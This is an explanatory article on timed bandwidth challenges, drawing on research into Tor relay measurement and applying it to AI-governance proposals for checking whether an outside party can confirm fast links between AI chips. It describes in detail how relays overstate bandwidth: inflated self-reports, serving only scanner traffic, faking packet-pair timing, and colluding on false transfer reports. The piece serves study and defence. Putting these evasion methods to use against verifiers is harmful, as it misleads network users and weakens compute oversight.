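# Timed bandwidth challenges between two chips, and what Tor relay measurement teaches about them

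## What is a timed bandwidth challenge, and why look to Tor?

A timed bandwidth challenge tests whether data can move at a stated rate. A verifier issues the challenge, and the prover, whose data rate is in question and who may cheat, must answer correctly within a deadline. Such tests matter wherever someone gains by claiming a faster connection than they have. Tor, an anonymity network that runs on volunteers' machines, is a well-documented case because it has long had to estimate the bandwidth of machines whose operators may lie. AI governance researchers now face the related question of whether the owner of two AI chips can convince an outsider that a fast connection joins them.

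### Proving a data rate to someone who doubts it

Suppose the owner of a connection claims that it carries 10 gigabits per second. The owner may have edited the traffic log, so the verifier asks for a demonstration instead. In the simplest version of the challenge, the verifier generates a large block of random bits, starts a clock, sends the block to the prover over the connection, and accepts only if the correct answer comes back in time. The bits must be random so that the prover can't prepare the answer in advance or compress the block. The answer must depend on the whole block, or the prover could discard most of it. The verifier must also use its own clock. If the block holds N bits and the correct answer arrives T seconds after the clock starts, the connection carried an average of at least N/T bits per second over that time.

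That figure is a lower bound on the connection's speed, because a prover can always delay its answer. A late answer therefore shows very little about how fast the connection can go.

Throughput, capacity and latency are easy to confuse. *FlashFlow* (Traudt, Jansen and Johnson, 2020), a proposal for measuring Tor's machines, uses "throughput" for the amount of traffic that something has forwarded and "capacity" for the most it could forward. Latency is the delay before a bit that enters at one end comes out at the other. Suppose connection A has a capacity of 10 gigabits per second and a latency of 50 milliseconds, and connection B has a capacity of 1 gigabit per second and a latency of 1 millisecond. B delivers a 1,000-bit message in about 1 millisecond, while A takes about 50. But A delivers a 1-gigabit block in 0.15 seconds (0.1 to send the block and 0.05 for the journey), while B takes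 slightly more than a second. If A's owner used it yesterday only for a video call at 5 megabits per second, its throughput was 5 megabits per second, and its capacity could not be worked out from that day's log.

A bandwidth challenge has to transfer a lot of data so that the delay has little effect on the result. In the same example, transferring 1 gigabit in 0.15 seconds gives 6.7 gigabits per second, well below A's capacity, because the delay takes up a third of the time. Transferring 100 gigabits gives 9.95 gigabits per second.

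The AI governance literature more often discusses timed challenges that measure latency, not bandwidth. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes one for locating chips. A server at a known place sends a chip a short question, the chip signs its reply with its own private key, and the server estimates the chip's distance from the delay. This takes only a few hundred bits, and the prover cannot make a signal travel faster than light. To test bandwidth, the verifier has to make the prover move a lot of data, and the result covers only the seconds of the test. A claim about sustained throughput, meaning throughput that holds over the whole period the claim covers, needs further evidence.

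### Links between AI chips

An accelerator is a chip built for the heavy arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most are graphics processors, or GPUs. Developers train a large model on thousands of accelerators at once, and the chips have to keep exchanging intermediate results while they work. An accelerator link is a high-bandwidth connection made for this exchange, such as NVIDIA's NVLink.

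Two accelerators without such a link can usually still communicate. O'Gara and colleagues point out that data can travel over PCIe, the general-purpose connection between a chip and its host computer, and reach another accelerator through the central processor, probably with some loss of performance. Showing that two chips can exchange messages therefore proves little. The dedicated link differs in how fast it carries data, which is why a verifier might want to test bandwidth.

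One reason to want the proof is to check what a chip owner declares. Under an agreement, a company might report how much computation it used for a training run. The report is complete only if it covers every chip that took part, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that a developer who can hide how a cluster is put together can also report selectively. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists remotely verifying which chips belong to the same cluster as an unsolved problem. An owner might, for example, declare that two chips sit side by side in one machine while one of them works in an undeclared cluster across town, and would then want the declared link to appear to work.

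The equipment already records some of the relevant information. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's H100 contains counters that track NVLink traffic. Cluster management software can also show an operator in detail how the equipment is connected. These records may be enough when the owner cooperates, but if the owner has something to hide, they have the same weakness as a traffic log, because they come from machines that the prover runs. O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether anyone could use management software to enforce restrictions without giving owners easy ways to tamper with it.

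The other reason is to support a rule about how chips may connect. In one arrangement that Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider promising in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, perhaps 128 chips have fast links to one another and very little bandwidth to anything outside. Because a challenge yields a lower bound on bandwidth, it could help to confirm that the fast links inside the group exist. It could not by itself confirm that the outside connection is slow, since an owner who wants to look slow can answer late. A challenge therefore suits a prover who is tempted to overstate bandwidth, and Tor's designers have had to deal with such provers.

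### Tor and its relays

Tor passes internet traffic through relays, which are publicly listed servers that volunteers run, to hide from observers which user is communicating with which website. In 2026 nothingtohide.nl's *Tor Network Health Dashboard* listed about 10,300 relays, with a combined capacity of 1,338 gigabits per second. *TorMult* (Sendner, Stang and colleagues, 2023) puts the number of daily users at about two million.

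A user's software, the client, builds a path called a circuit through three relays, each of which adds or removes one layer of encryption. The first relay, the guard, sees the user's internet address, and the last, the exit, sees the destination, but neither sees both. The middle relay passes traffic between them so that they don't connect directly. The client picks relays at random, but the Tor Project's *Path selection and constraints* has it weight the choice by each relay's bandwidth. With equal odds, a home connection would receive as many circuits as a server in a data centre and would be overloaded.

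For this the client needs a list of relays and their weights that it can trust. A small group of servers, the directory authorities, supplies it. The Tor Project, the organisation behind the software, calls them "semi-trusted" and puts their number at around five to ten. The list comes about in steps:

1. Each relay uploads a signed description of itself to the authorities, including the bandwidth that its operator is willing to provide and that the relay claims to have observed in recent transfers.
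2. Some of the authorities also measure relays from outside, or take the results from someone who does. These are the bandwidth authorities. Sendner and colleagues give their typical number as six, while the Tor Project's own introduction to the process counts four among ten directory authorities.
3. The authorities exchange votes and sign a joint document, the consensus, which they renew every hour.

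Each relay in the consensus has a consensus weight, which combines what the relay reports about itself with what the bandwidth authorities measured. A client's chance of choosing a relay for a given position is roughly that relay's share of the total weight of all relays eligible for the position, adjusted to balance the load between guards, middles and exits. For example, a relay with 2% of the eligible weight fills that position in about 2% of circuits.

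A larger weight is what an operator who wants to spy on users needs most, though most operators would see it only as extra load. *PeerFlow* (Johnson, Jansen and colleagues, 2017) describes what each position in a circuit offers such an operator. A malicious guard's operator can try to recognise which website a user is visiting from the pattern of encrypted traffic. An operator who holds both the guard and the exit can match the timing of traffic entering and leaving the circuit, and so connect the user to the destination. An operator who holds all three relays can make that connection without matching timings.

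The Record's *A mysterious threat actor is running hundreds of malicious Tor relays* describes one such operator, a group labelled KAX17. A researcher known as Nusenu found that it had been active since at least 2017 and ran more than 900 servers at its peak. At one point, by Nusenu's estimate, a user had a 16% chance of entering Tor through one of the group's relays, a 35% chance of passing through one in the middle position, and up to a 5% chance of leaving through one. If those choices are independent, the group controlled both ends of up to about 0.8% of circuits. Doubling its share at both ends would quadruple that figure. The risk is also uneven across users, because clients keep the same entry relay, or guard, for two or three months. During that time, a user with a hostile guard would also meet a hostile exit in up to one circuit in twenty.

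KAX17 is evidence of a motive for lying about bandwidth, though the group itself seems to have rented hundreds of fast servers instead. Nobody has publicly established who the group was or what it wanted, as gk (2022) notes in *Malicious relays and the health of the Tor network*, a post on the Tor Project's blog. An operator who can persuade the authorities that a modest server is fast gets the same position for less money. According to Sendner and colleagues, a common requirement of attacks on Tor users is to draw as much user traffic as possible with as few resources as possible. The usual measure of success is the inflation factor, which is how many times larger a prover's credited bandwidth or weight is than its true contribution justifies. A relay that provides 1% of the network's capacity and holds 5% of the weight has an inflation factor of 5.

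Tor's authorities often cannot tell whether two relays have the same operator, a problem that also matters for links between chips. Clients never put two relays from the same "family", meaning relays with a common operator, into one circuit, but they know of a family only if the operator declares it. gk reports that in 2021 the Tor Project noticed relays that seemed to belong to one operator but had not been declared as a family, and later thought it fair to attribute them to KAX17.

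### Who controls the two ends

Every data-rate test has a sender and a receiver, and what the verifier can conclude depends heavily on who controls them.

In Tor's outside measurements, the verifier controls a machine at one end of the path and can record what that machine sent or received, and when. A bandwidth authority's scanner requests a file through the relay being measured and a second relay, and times the download. Traudt and colleagues propose a more forceful version, in which a team of measuring machines sends the relay as much traffic as it can handle. The verifier cannot demonstrate a higher rate than its own machines can send or receive, so Traudt and colleagues add together the results of several measurers.

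Peers can also report on each other's speed. Tor relays exchange traffic all day, so each could record its neighbours' speeds and send them to the authorities, who would combine them into weights. EigenSpeed, an earlier scheme that Johnson and colleagues examine, works this way, and so does their own PeerFlow. The verifier then needs no measuring machine, but it depends on the peers' reports, and some of those peers may be colluding with the prover or be the prover under another name.

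In the third arrangement, the prover controls both ends, as is normal for an accelerator link. The owner has both chips, the link between them, the host computers and their software, and the room. A verifier's challenge reaches the chips over the owner's network, and the reply comes back the same way. The verifier can time that reply with its own clock, but it wants to find out whether the data crossed the link in the meantime, took some other route, or never needed to move. The two chips are colluding ends, meaning a sender and a receiver on the path under test that are under the same control or acting together.

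Tor has long used outside measurement in practice. Its first scanner, TorFlow, dates from 2011 and its successor from 2018, and researchers have attacked both. The peer schemes also have a long record, but it consists of designs, prototypes and simulated attacks rather than daily service. The record on colluding ends is thinner. Two Tor relays with one secret owner can report large transfers to each other that never took place, and Johnson and colleagues count exposing such false claims among the major difficulties that audited activity logs do not remove. But those two relays operate among thousands of others, many of them honest, which exchange traffic with the pair and can report on it. When a link joins only two chips, both with the same owner, no third party can report on their traffic.

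## How do relays overstate their bandwidth, and why did outside scanning not stop it?

Each relay's consensus weight starts from a bandwidth figure that the relay reports. Tor's outside scanners run test downloads, but they use the results only to scale that figure, so a false report still raises the weight. A relay can also recognise the test downloads and serve them well while dropping users' traffic. Researchers described both attacks more than a decade ago, and in 2026 the authorities still calculate weights largely the same way.

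### What a relay reports about itself

The Tor program on each relay records how much traffic it forwards. A relay's observed bandwidth is the highest rate it sustained over any 10-second period in the last five days. The operator may also have set a rate limit, and the advertised bandwidth is the lower of the two numbers. A relay with an observed bandwidth of 8 megabytes per second (MB/s) and a limit of 5 MB/s advertises 5 MB/s. Relays publish these figures every 18 hours, according to Traudt and colleagues.

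The relay signs its report, but the signature only proves who sent it. An operator can modify the relay's program to report any number. Johnson and colleagues call this the liar attack and trace it to work by Bauer and others in 2007. The attack takes few resources, because reporting a larger number uses no extra bandwidth. Tor's developers built TorFlow so that weights would no longer depend entirely on what relays reported.

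### How TorFlow corrected the reports

Loesing, Perry and Gibson (2011), in *Bandwidth Scanner specification*, set out how TorFlow ran its test downloads:

1. The scanner sorts the relays by past performance and takes a group of 50 with similar results.
2. It picks two relays from the group, starting with those it has tested least, and builds a circuit through them.
3. It downloads a file through the circuit from the bandwidth authority's own web server. The file is 8 megabytes for the fastest relays and 128 kilobytes for the slowest.
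4. It divides the number of bytes received by the time taken.
5. It goes on until it has selected every relay in the group at least five times, and then starts on the next group.

The scanner needs two relays because most relays refuse to connect to websites and have to be paired with an exit. A slow partner can hold back a fast relay, so TorFlow paired similar relays and threw out any download slower than the relay's own average. According to a comment in its code, reproduced in sbws' *Torflow aggregation and scaling*, speeds varied too much for a filter based on standard deviation to remove many downloads. If five downloads through a relay ran at 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 1.0 and 1.4 MB/s, their average would be 0.6. TorFlow would drop the first three and record the average of the other two, 1.2. This is fair to a good relay with slow partners, but it also favours a relay that is fast only some of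 the time.

Every hour, TorFlow turned the results into weights:

weight = advertised bandwidth × (relay's measured speed ÷ mean measured speed of all relays)

The measured speed in this formula is the speed of a single download through a relay that is also busy with users' traffic, so it mostly shows how much room the relay has for one more download. If a relay is more crowded than average, the ratio is below 1 and the relay's weight falls, which sends some users elsewhere. The ratio is a poor measure of total capacity, since a relay with 10 MB/s and a relay with 100 MB/s might both deliver the test file at 1 MB/s. Their difference in capacity affects their weights through the bandwidth each relay reports for itself.

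A false report can survive this correction if it is inflated enough to offset the reduction. Suppose the mean measured speed is 1 MB/s. An honest relay with a capacity of 10 MB/s advertises 10 and performs at the mean, so its weight is 10 × 1 = 10. Another relay can carry only 0.1 MB/s, so its test downloads run at a tenth of the mean at best. If it reported honestly, its weight would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If its operator advertises 100 MB/s instead, the correction removes 90% of the claim, but the weight is still 100 × 0.1 = 10, the same as the honest relay's, which has a hundred times the capacity.

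If an operator multiplies a relay's reported bandwidth by some factor, its weight rises by the same factor unless its measured speed drops. The speed will probably drop somewhat, because a higher weight attracts users, whose traffic slows the test downloads. The directory authorities publish the median of the weights they receive, which protects against one faulty scanner but not against a false report, because every scanner multiplies by the same reported figure.

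According to Johnson and colleagues, the authorities would assign no relay more than 10 MB/s. They calculated that a relay providing 100 kilobytes per second, then the minimum for clients to use it, could reach that limit by lying. They also thought that someone could detect such a large exaggeration.

### Serving the test and dropping everyone else

When a relay overstates its capacity, real users crowd it and slow down the scanner's tests. The relay can avoid this by forwarding the scanner's traffic and dropping the rest, which Johnson and colleagues call selective denial of service. The scanner then measures plenty of spare capacity.

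To do this, the relay has to know which circuits are tests. That was easy in TorFlow because each test circuit had one of a few known scanners at one end and a fixed web address at the other. Thill demonstrated the technique. An exit could save even more bandwidth by sending the scanner a short fake file instead of fetching the real one, since TorFlow checked neither the web server's certificate nor the length of the download.

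It is hard for a scanner to hide its tests from guards and exits. In their normal positions, a guard sees the scanner's machine and an exit sees its web server. The scanner could conceal a test by putting the relay in the middle of the circuit, where it would see only its neighbours, but clients rarely use guards and exits there, so the test would look suspicious. Johnson and colleagues credit Biryukov and others (2013) with observing that any scanning scheme has to stop relays from detecting and favouring its probes.

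Johnson and colleagues then tried both attacks together in Shadow, a network simulator, using modified Tor code. Their private network had 498 relays, 7,500 clients, four directory authorities and one bandwidth authority running TorFlow. They ran the simulation three times with one exit relay, which had a 300 megabit-per-second connection, behaving honestly. In six more runs, the same relay forwarded only TorFlow's test traffic and reported 125,000 kilobytes per second, more than three times what its connection could carry.

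| Median result for the test relay | Honest | Attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Goodput (useful data forwarded), MiB/s | 22.5 | 0.2 |
| Share of consensus weight | 7% | 11% |

The honest relay gained 7/22.5 = 0.31 percentage points of weight for each MiB/s (1,048,576 bytes per second) it carried, while the attacking relay gained 11/0.2 = 55. The ratio between them is an inflation factor of 177. Most of that comes from the attacking relay carrying about 112 times less traffic, since its gain in weight was only 1.6 times the honest relay's.

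The factor is therefore very sensitive to the small amount of traffic that the attacking relay still carried. That amount was 0.2 MiB/s, with a standard deviation of 0.1 MiB/s, and at 0.3 MiB/s the factor would have been 118. This doesn't change the practical conclusion much, because either factor would be very attractive to an attacker.

Johnson and colleagues estimate from the factor of 177 that an operator with 1% of Tor's bandwidth could attract 64% of client connections. The calculation multiplies the operator's 1% by 177 and leaves the other 99% unchanged, which gives 1.77 / (1.77 + 0.99). It assumes that the factor holds as the attacker adds relays, but the simulation used only one.

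An attacker can benefit from attracting users to a relay even if it then drops their traffic. An attacker at both ends of a circuit can match timings while the connection is still being set up, before any web page has to cross the relay. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the attacker could do this and then immediately stop accepting data.

There is much more public evidence that these attacks work in tests than that anyone has used them on the live network. Even KAX17 seems to have rented real capacity. Tor contributors acknowledged the weakness on a Tor mailing list, where dawuud (2017), in *Analyzing bwauth disagreements*, complained that TorFlow was easier to game because its measurements were not distributed. Another participant agreed but said that changing this would require a major redesign.

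### The scanner that Tor uses now

TorFlow's replacement is sbws, short for Simple Bandwidth Scanner. Matt Traudt, later FlashFlow's first author, and a developer known as juga started it in 2018, according to Tor Project's *Simple bandwidth scanner (sbws)*. Besides its security problems, TorFlow was not easy to install or maintain, according to Tor Project's *torflow in detail*.

The new scanner, sbws, still times downloads through two relays, but it chooses the partner and the amount of data more carefully. It looks for a partner with at least twice the consensus weight of the relay being tested, so that the partner is less likely to be the bottleneck. It then requests a randomly chosen 16 MiB section of a large file. It discards the result if the download takes less than 5 seconds or more than 10, then requests a bigger section if the download was too fast or a smaller one if it was too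 slow. At 1 MiB/s, for example, the 16 MiB section would take 16 seconds and be discarded, but an 8 MiB section would take 8 seconds and count. The scanner aims for at least five downloads that count.

This gives steadier measurements than TorFlow's fixed file sizes, but it can't establish a fast relay's capacity. A single stream through Tor's standard software can't go much above 11 MB/s, or 88 megabits per second, which is less than a tenth of what a gigabit connection can carry. So sbws still relies on the relay's report for the scale of its estimate, using TorFlow's scaling method.

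One change to sbws strengthened that dependence. sbws' *Changelog* (2025) records that until August 2021, a relay's previous consensus weight could hold down a newly reported figure. The developers removed this limit because it kept new relays, and relays that had been offline, from growing. The limit would presumably also have slowed a relay that suddenly reported a large false increase.

Test traffic also remains recognisable in principle. *Deploying Simple Bandwidth Scanner*, the sbws setup guide, specifies a web server with a fixed address or a domain name. Since version 2.1.0 (August 2024), sbws has tested every relay as the first hop in the circuit. This makes it harder for the tested relay to fake the web server's answer, because its partner now connects to the server. But the tested relay receives traffic directly from the scanner's machine, so it can watch for that machine's address.

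The authorities were not yet running that version on 13 November 2026, when the Tor Project's *Consensus Health* (2026) recorded their status. Four of them (moria1, tor26, gabelmoo and dannenberg) were voting with scanner results, each for between 9,569 and 9,733 relays. All four used sbws 1.9.0, from December 2023, although version 2.2.0 had been out for a year. Version 1.9.0 and newer versions can also test by uploading data, but the network's settings that day limited the scanners to downloads.

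The number of working scanners varies. On 17 October, nothingtohide.nl's *Directory Authorities by Network Health* (2026) listed seven of the nine voting authorities as bandwidth authorities. By 13 November, two of the seven, longclaw and faravahar, were voting without measured values. The Tor Project (2026) had reported the same problem with longclaw in February. The scanners are also slow. Each of the four listed about 300 hours (twelve and a half days) as the time needed to report on half the network, and its file included measurements up to four weeks old.

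Johnson and colleagues got their factor of 177 by testing TorFlow, not sbws. But both scanners share the conditions that made the attacks work. The relay supplies the number that sets the scale, and the test comes from a machine that the relay can learn to recognise.

### Estimating bandwidth from the gap between packets

Test downloads use a lot of data. According to the sbws guide, operators should expect 12 to 15 gigabytes of traffic a day at the web server. A scanner could avoid most of that traffic by using the packet pair, a method network researchers use to infer capacity from the spacing between two packets, but the machine under test can fake the result.

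The method relies on the time a link takes to transmit a packet. A 1,500-byte (12,000-bit) packet takes 1.2 milliseconds at 10 megabits per second and 0.12 milliseconds at 100. If a verifier sends two such packets back to back, the slowest link on the path spaces them apart by the time it takes to transmit one packet, and faster links further on leave the gap unchanged. The capacity of the slowest link is therefore S/Δ, where S is the packet size and Δ is the gap.

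The verifier can't measure this gap directly, because it appears at the prover's end. The prover is supposed to answer each packet on arrival, so that the replies reach the verifier with the same gap. Karame, Gubler and Čapkun (2009), in *On the Security of Bottleneck Bandwidth Estimation Techniques*, explain how a prover can exploit this reliance on its reply timing. A prover on a 10-megabit link waits until both packets have arrived and then sends its replies 0.12 milliseconds apart. The verifier divides 12,000 bits by 0.12 milliseconds and gets 100 megabits per second. The replies are small, so the slow link does not spread them out again.

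A prover can appear slower just as easily, by delaying its second reply by S × (1/claimed bandwidth − 1/true bandwidth). Making a 100-megabit link look like a 10-megabit one takes a delay of 1.08 milliseconds. Karame and colleagues tried such attacks over real connections between Switzerland, Germany and the United States. The verifier could hardly distinguish the false results from honest ones, and some of the attacks needed only ordinary traffic-shaping software.

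A related method compares the round-trip times of small and large packets. On a slow link, the large packets take noticeably longer. A prover can hide the difference by delaying its replies to the small packets, which is how Karame and colleagues made a 10-megabit connection look like a 100-megabit one.

Unpredictable packet contents stop a prover from answering a challenge before it arrives, but the prover can still delay its answer. Karame and colleagues therefore also looked for statistical signs of cheating in a trial on 200 machines in PlanetLab, a research network. Their tests detected 68% of the provers that had modified their network interface, and wrongly flagged about 19% of the honest ones. An authority that acted on results like these would punish many honest operators.

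The attack becomes much harder if the prover has to send large packets itself, because these queue up on its own slow link whatever its software does. Transferring a whole block of data, as in the simplest timed challenge, makes the attack harder for the same reason. But Karame and colleagues pointed out that a prover can share its credentials with other machines it controls, so the verifier may measure the fastest of them instead. They doubted that anyone could fully secure these estimates without trusted equipment, such as a router next to the prover that measures the link and signs the result.

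### Honest reports are inaccurate too

Even when a relay doesn't cheat, its report is a poor guide to its capacity, because it can only observe the traffic that clients send through it. A new relay has forwarded nothing and reports a low bandwidth. This gives it a low weight, so few clients use it and it has little chance to observe a higher rate.

Traudt and colleagues measured the error in 11 years of published reports, up to July 2019. They had no independent record of true capacities, so for each relay they used the highest bandwidth it had advertised in the preceding year. By this standard, the typical relay understated its capacity by 28% on average, and a quarter of relays understated it by 49% or more. At worst, the network's total was 60% too low. The real errors may be larger, since a relay that was never busy that year would not have shown its full capacity.

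To check this, they ran an experiment on the live network in August 2019, after a safety review and a public notice that let operators opt out. They flooded relays one at a time with traffic for 20 seconds each, and the relays' own software recorded the higher rate and reported it as usual. The experiment took 51 hours and reached 4,867 relays, while attempts on another 2,132 timed out. The estimated capacity of the network, which is the sum of all advertised bandwidths, rose by about 200 gigabits per second, or roughly 50%. It fell again as the busy 20 seconds dropped out of the relays' five-day records.

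Even this figure is probably too low. All the traffic came from one machine with a 1-gigabit connection, so an idle relay with a faster connection could not have shown its full speed. The relays that timed out contributed nothing. When Traudt announced the experiment, someone replied on the Tor Project's mailing list that sbws used only one stream at a time for 5 to 10 seconds, and suggested using several circuits and 20-second tests if flooding made a significant difference. The sbws documentation still describes 5-to-10-second downloads.

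Other researchers have tried to get better estimates from the existing tests. *MLEFlow* (Darir, Sibai and colleagues, 2022) combined each relay's past measurements statistically and raised median download speeds by 30% in simulation. It addresses accuracy and load balancing, which is a different problem from relays that deliberately overstate their bandwidth.

Honest errors still make lying more rewarding. If every other relay reports two-thirds of its true capacity, as the 2019 result would imply on average, a small relay that reports its full capacity gets about 1.5 times its fair share of the weight without exaggerating. Large errors also make lies harder to spot. A sudden jump in a relay's reported capacity is weak evidence of cheating when a burst of traffic can cause the same jump in an honest relay's report.

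The flooding experiment also showed that an operator can raise a relay's reported bandwidth without modifying the software. The Tor program records the relay's highest 10-second throughput from the last five days, so an operator can keep the advertised figure at its peak by sending a short burst of traffic through the relay every few days, even if the relay carries little the rest of the time.

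## Can relays be trusted to measure one another?

Relays can limit one another's false claims, but only if cheaters supply a small part of the network's capacity or the authorities already know some relays they can trust. When relays report on one another, there are no test downloads for a cheater to recognise, but the relays may agree on false reports beforehand.

Researchers have worked out two schemes in detail for relays to measure one another, but Tor has adopted neither. EigenSpeed, from 2009, has serious flaws. PeerFlow, from 2017, has a proven limit on what a small group of cheaters can gain.

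### How EigenSpeed turns speeds into weights

*EigenSpeed* (Snader and Borisov, 2009) pools relays' observations so that all members of a peer-to-peer network share one estimate of each member's bandwidth. If every relay relied only on its own observations, a malicious relay could reserve its bandwidth for a single victim, who would then prefer it to all the others.

Each relay keeps a running average of how fast single streams (individual connections) run between it and every other relay. The authorities collect these averages in a matrix T, where the entry T_ij is the speed that relay i reports for relay j. They then calculate the weights:

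1. They set each relay's report about itself to zero.
2. They compare T_ij with T_ji, which describe the same connection from its two ends, and replace both with the smaller.
3. They divide each row by its sum, so that it adds up to 1.
4. They divide the starting weight equally among a few relays that they trust. Each relay then passes its weight on to the others in the proportions given by its row, and the authorities repeat this until the weights almost stop changing.

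The second step prevents a relay from raising its recorded speed by lying alone. If C reports a speed of 10 with A, and A truthfully reports 1, the matrix contains 1. A relay might also report zero for every other relay so that it receives weight but passes none on. The step prevents this too, because the zeros now apply in both directions and the relay receives no weight from the others.

The fourth step approximates the matrix's principal eigenvector, which here is the set of weights that another round of passing on would leave unchanged. A relay gets a high weight if relays with high weights report high speeds with it. Google's PageRank ranks web pages in a similar way. Because the second step makes the matrix symmetric, the eigenvector has a simple form:

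weight of relay i = sum of row i ÷ sum of all rows (before step 3)

Having relays measure one another works well when all relays are honest. Snader and Borisov simulated 1,000 nodes with bandwidths taken from Tor, and the correlation between the logarithms of estimated and true bandwidth was above 0.9 even in the worst case.

### What two colluding relays gain

Suppose a network has four relays, A, B, C and D, and a stream between any two of them runs at a speed of 1. Each relay's speeds add up to 3, so each relay gets 25% of the weight. Now suppose C and D both report a speed of 10 with each other, although no data has moved between them. Taking the smaller of their two reports doesn't expose the false claim, because the reports agree.

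| | A | B | C | D | Row sum | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 10% |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 10% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 12 | 40% |
| D | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 12 | 40% |

C and D together have gone from 50% of the weight to 80%. If they had reported 100, they would have 97%. Snader and Borisov call this a fat pipe attack.

The first defence is to start the weight at trusted relays and stop early, before much of it builds up among the colluders. Weight can then reach the colluders only through their connections with honest relays. In a network of 1,000 equally fast relays with ten colluders, an honest relay passes only about 1% of its weight to the group in each round. The colluders keep most of that weight by falsely reporting high bandwidth among themselves, but they need many rounds to accumulate a large share.

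Even with this method, colluding relays in simulation raised their estimated bandwidth by a factor of 4, and one climbed from 287th place to third. Snader and Borisov therefore added a test for lying relays, which compares each relay's own row with the final weights. If the two differ by more than a threshold, the authorities remove the relay and recalculate the weights. The test caught seven of ten colluders, and the other three gained only slightly.

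Snader's later thesis, which Johnson and colleagues treat as the definitive version of EigenSpeed, has a second test. It removes any relay whose weight rises by more than 10% between the first and second rounds. In the four-relay example, if A is the only trusted relay, C and D each hold 33.3% of the weight after one round and 38.9% after two. That is a rise of 17%, so the test removes both.

### Turning the tests against honest relays

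Relays that fail a test join unmeasured newcomers in a pool of "unevaluated" relays. In a network of n relays, EigenSpeed gives each relay in the pool 1/n of the total weight. Johnson and colleagues point out that a botnet of 20,000 hijacked computers could join a network of 7,000 honest relays and receive 74% of the weight (20,000/27,000) while contributing almost no bandwidth.

The authorities could prevent this by giving the whole pool a tiny share, such as 1%. But then any relay in the pool receives almost no traffic, so an attacker can do great damage by getting honest relays put in the pool.

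Johnson and colleagues worked out how an attacker could make honest relays look like liars, using the 5,589 relays that clients could choose in a 2015 copy of Tor's consensus. The attacker's relays exchange real traffic, at ordinary speed, with all the trusted relays and with the honest relays they want to frame. They ignore all other relays and report false transfers among themselves. In the first round of the calculation, the trusted relays pass weight to the attacker's relays. In the second, the attacker's relays pass much of that weight to the framed relays, whose weights jump as a lying relay's would.

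If 20% of honest relays are trusted, an attacker with 558 relays and 2.83% of the bandwidth could frame 559 honest relays. If the attacker's relays also report false transfers among themselves at the ordinary speed, the framed relays' weights rise by about 22% between the two rounds, more than twice the permitted 10%. If only 5% of honest relays are trusted, 447 malicious relays with 1.92% of the bandwidth could frame 1,118. The attacker can repeat this with new relays, and doesn't need to frame the whole network, because the largest 464 relays provided half of the network's bandwidth.

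Raising the threshold above 20% would protect the framed relays, but Johnson and colleagues show that colluders can then take a large share of the weight. In their "targeted liar attack", the colluders serve the trusted relays at ordinary speed, give the other honest relays nothing, and report very high speeds among themselves. The calculation starts with the trusted relays, so the colluders gain weight by serving them well, and the false reports keep that weight within the group.

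| Honest relays that are trusted | Colluding relays | Share of bandwidth | Share of weight | Inflation factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,191 | 3.49% | 98.2% | 28.1 |
| 10% | 2,235 | 3.70% | 93.9% | 25.4 |
| 20% | 1,117 | 3.70% | 79.5% | 21.5 |
| 30% | 1,397 | 6.52% | 48.5% | 7.4 |

The colluders reported 100 times the ordinary speed in the first three cases and 15 times in the last. In all four, the test that compares a relay's row with the final weights rated them less suspicious than the honest relays outside the trusted group, so any threshold that removed the colluders would also have removed those honest relays.

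These calculations favor EigenSpeed by assuming that all honest streams run at the same speed. Real speeds vary, which makes honest relays look suspicious even without an attack. When Johnson and colleagues instead used relays' total reported bandwidths, with 10% of relays trusted and no attacker, some honest relays' weights rose by as much as 86% between the two rounds. However, the attacks need many relays, each with its own internet address, and somebody would probably notice 4,191 relays joining a network of 5,589.

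The introduction to the PeerFlow paper gives a much larger figure for EigenSpeed, claiming that an adversary could receive up to 420 times more client traffic than it should. Johnson and colleagues never explain what this number measures, and none of their attack tables leads to it. When they compare the schemes later in the paper, they put EigenSpeed's factor at up to 28.1. Traudt and colleagues, two of whom also worked on PeerFlow, later repeated the range of 7.4 to 28.1. Unlike the 420 figure, that range is backed by calculations, but it covers only the cases Johnson and colleagues chose to report, and an attacker might do better.

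### How PeerFlow counts traffic

PeerFlow replaces the speed of single streams with the number of bytes that relays have exchanged. Only the larger relays measure. For each position in a circuit, the authorities pick the largest relays that together provide a fraction μ of the capacity, and Johnson and colleagues set μ at 0.75. In the Tor network of January 2015, that would have meant 400 guards, 749 middle relays and 145 exits. To measure a relay R:

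1. Each measuring relay counts the bytes it sends to R and receives from R, with separate totals for the times it served as guard, middle or exit. A middle relay also separates traffic on the client's side of the circuit from traffic on the destination's side.
2. It adds random noise to each total. Without this, someone who saw the totals could match them to a known transfer and work out which relays had carried it.
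3. It divides each total by the probability that clients choose it for that position. If clients pick it as guard for 2% of circuits and it exchanged 20 gigabytes with R in that position, it estimates that all guards together exchanged 20/0.02 = 1,000 gigabytes with R.
4. The authorities sort the estimates for each position by size. Each estimate carries a voting weight in proportion to the capacity that the measuring relay has already proved. They discard a fraction λ of the voting weight at each end and combine the rest.
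5. They add up the estimates from the client's side and those from the destination's side, and credit R with the larger sum. R's traffic as a middle relay appears on both sides, so adding the two together would count it twice.

The fourth step is the main protection against false transfers. Suppose five relays with equal voting weights and equal chances of selection measure C, which has carried about 100 gigabytes. Four honest relays estimate 90, 95, 100 and 110 gigabytes. The fifth, C's partner D, reports 10,000. When no relays are trusted, Johnson and colleagues set λ at 0.256, so the authorities discard one estimate at each end, the 90 and the 10,000. The remaining three average 102. D's false report therefore gains C almost nothing, whereas in EigenSpeed a single false entry could dominate the whole row.

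If the authorities trust some relays, they also calculate a figure for R from those relays' reports alone. This figure is the ceiling on R's credit, even if other relays collude to raise it. The floor is τ/(μ(1−λ)) times the ceiling, where τ is the share of capacity that the trusted relays provide, and it protects an honest relay from false low reports. With τ at 0.2, Johnson and colleagues set λ at 0.497, and the floor is about 53% of the ceiling.

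R's own report is still useful, because a relay with few users has no other way to indicate that it has room for more. If R reports spare capacity, its weight can rise to at most 25% above the capacity it has already shown. The next increase is also calculated from shown capacity, so a relay that reports spare capacity without ever showing it gets the 25% only once.

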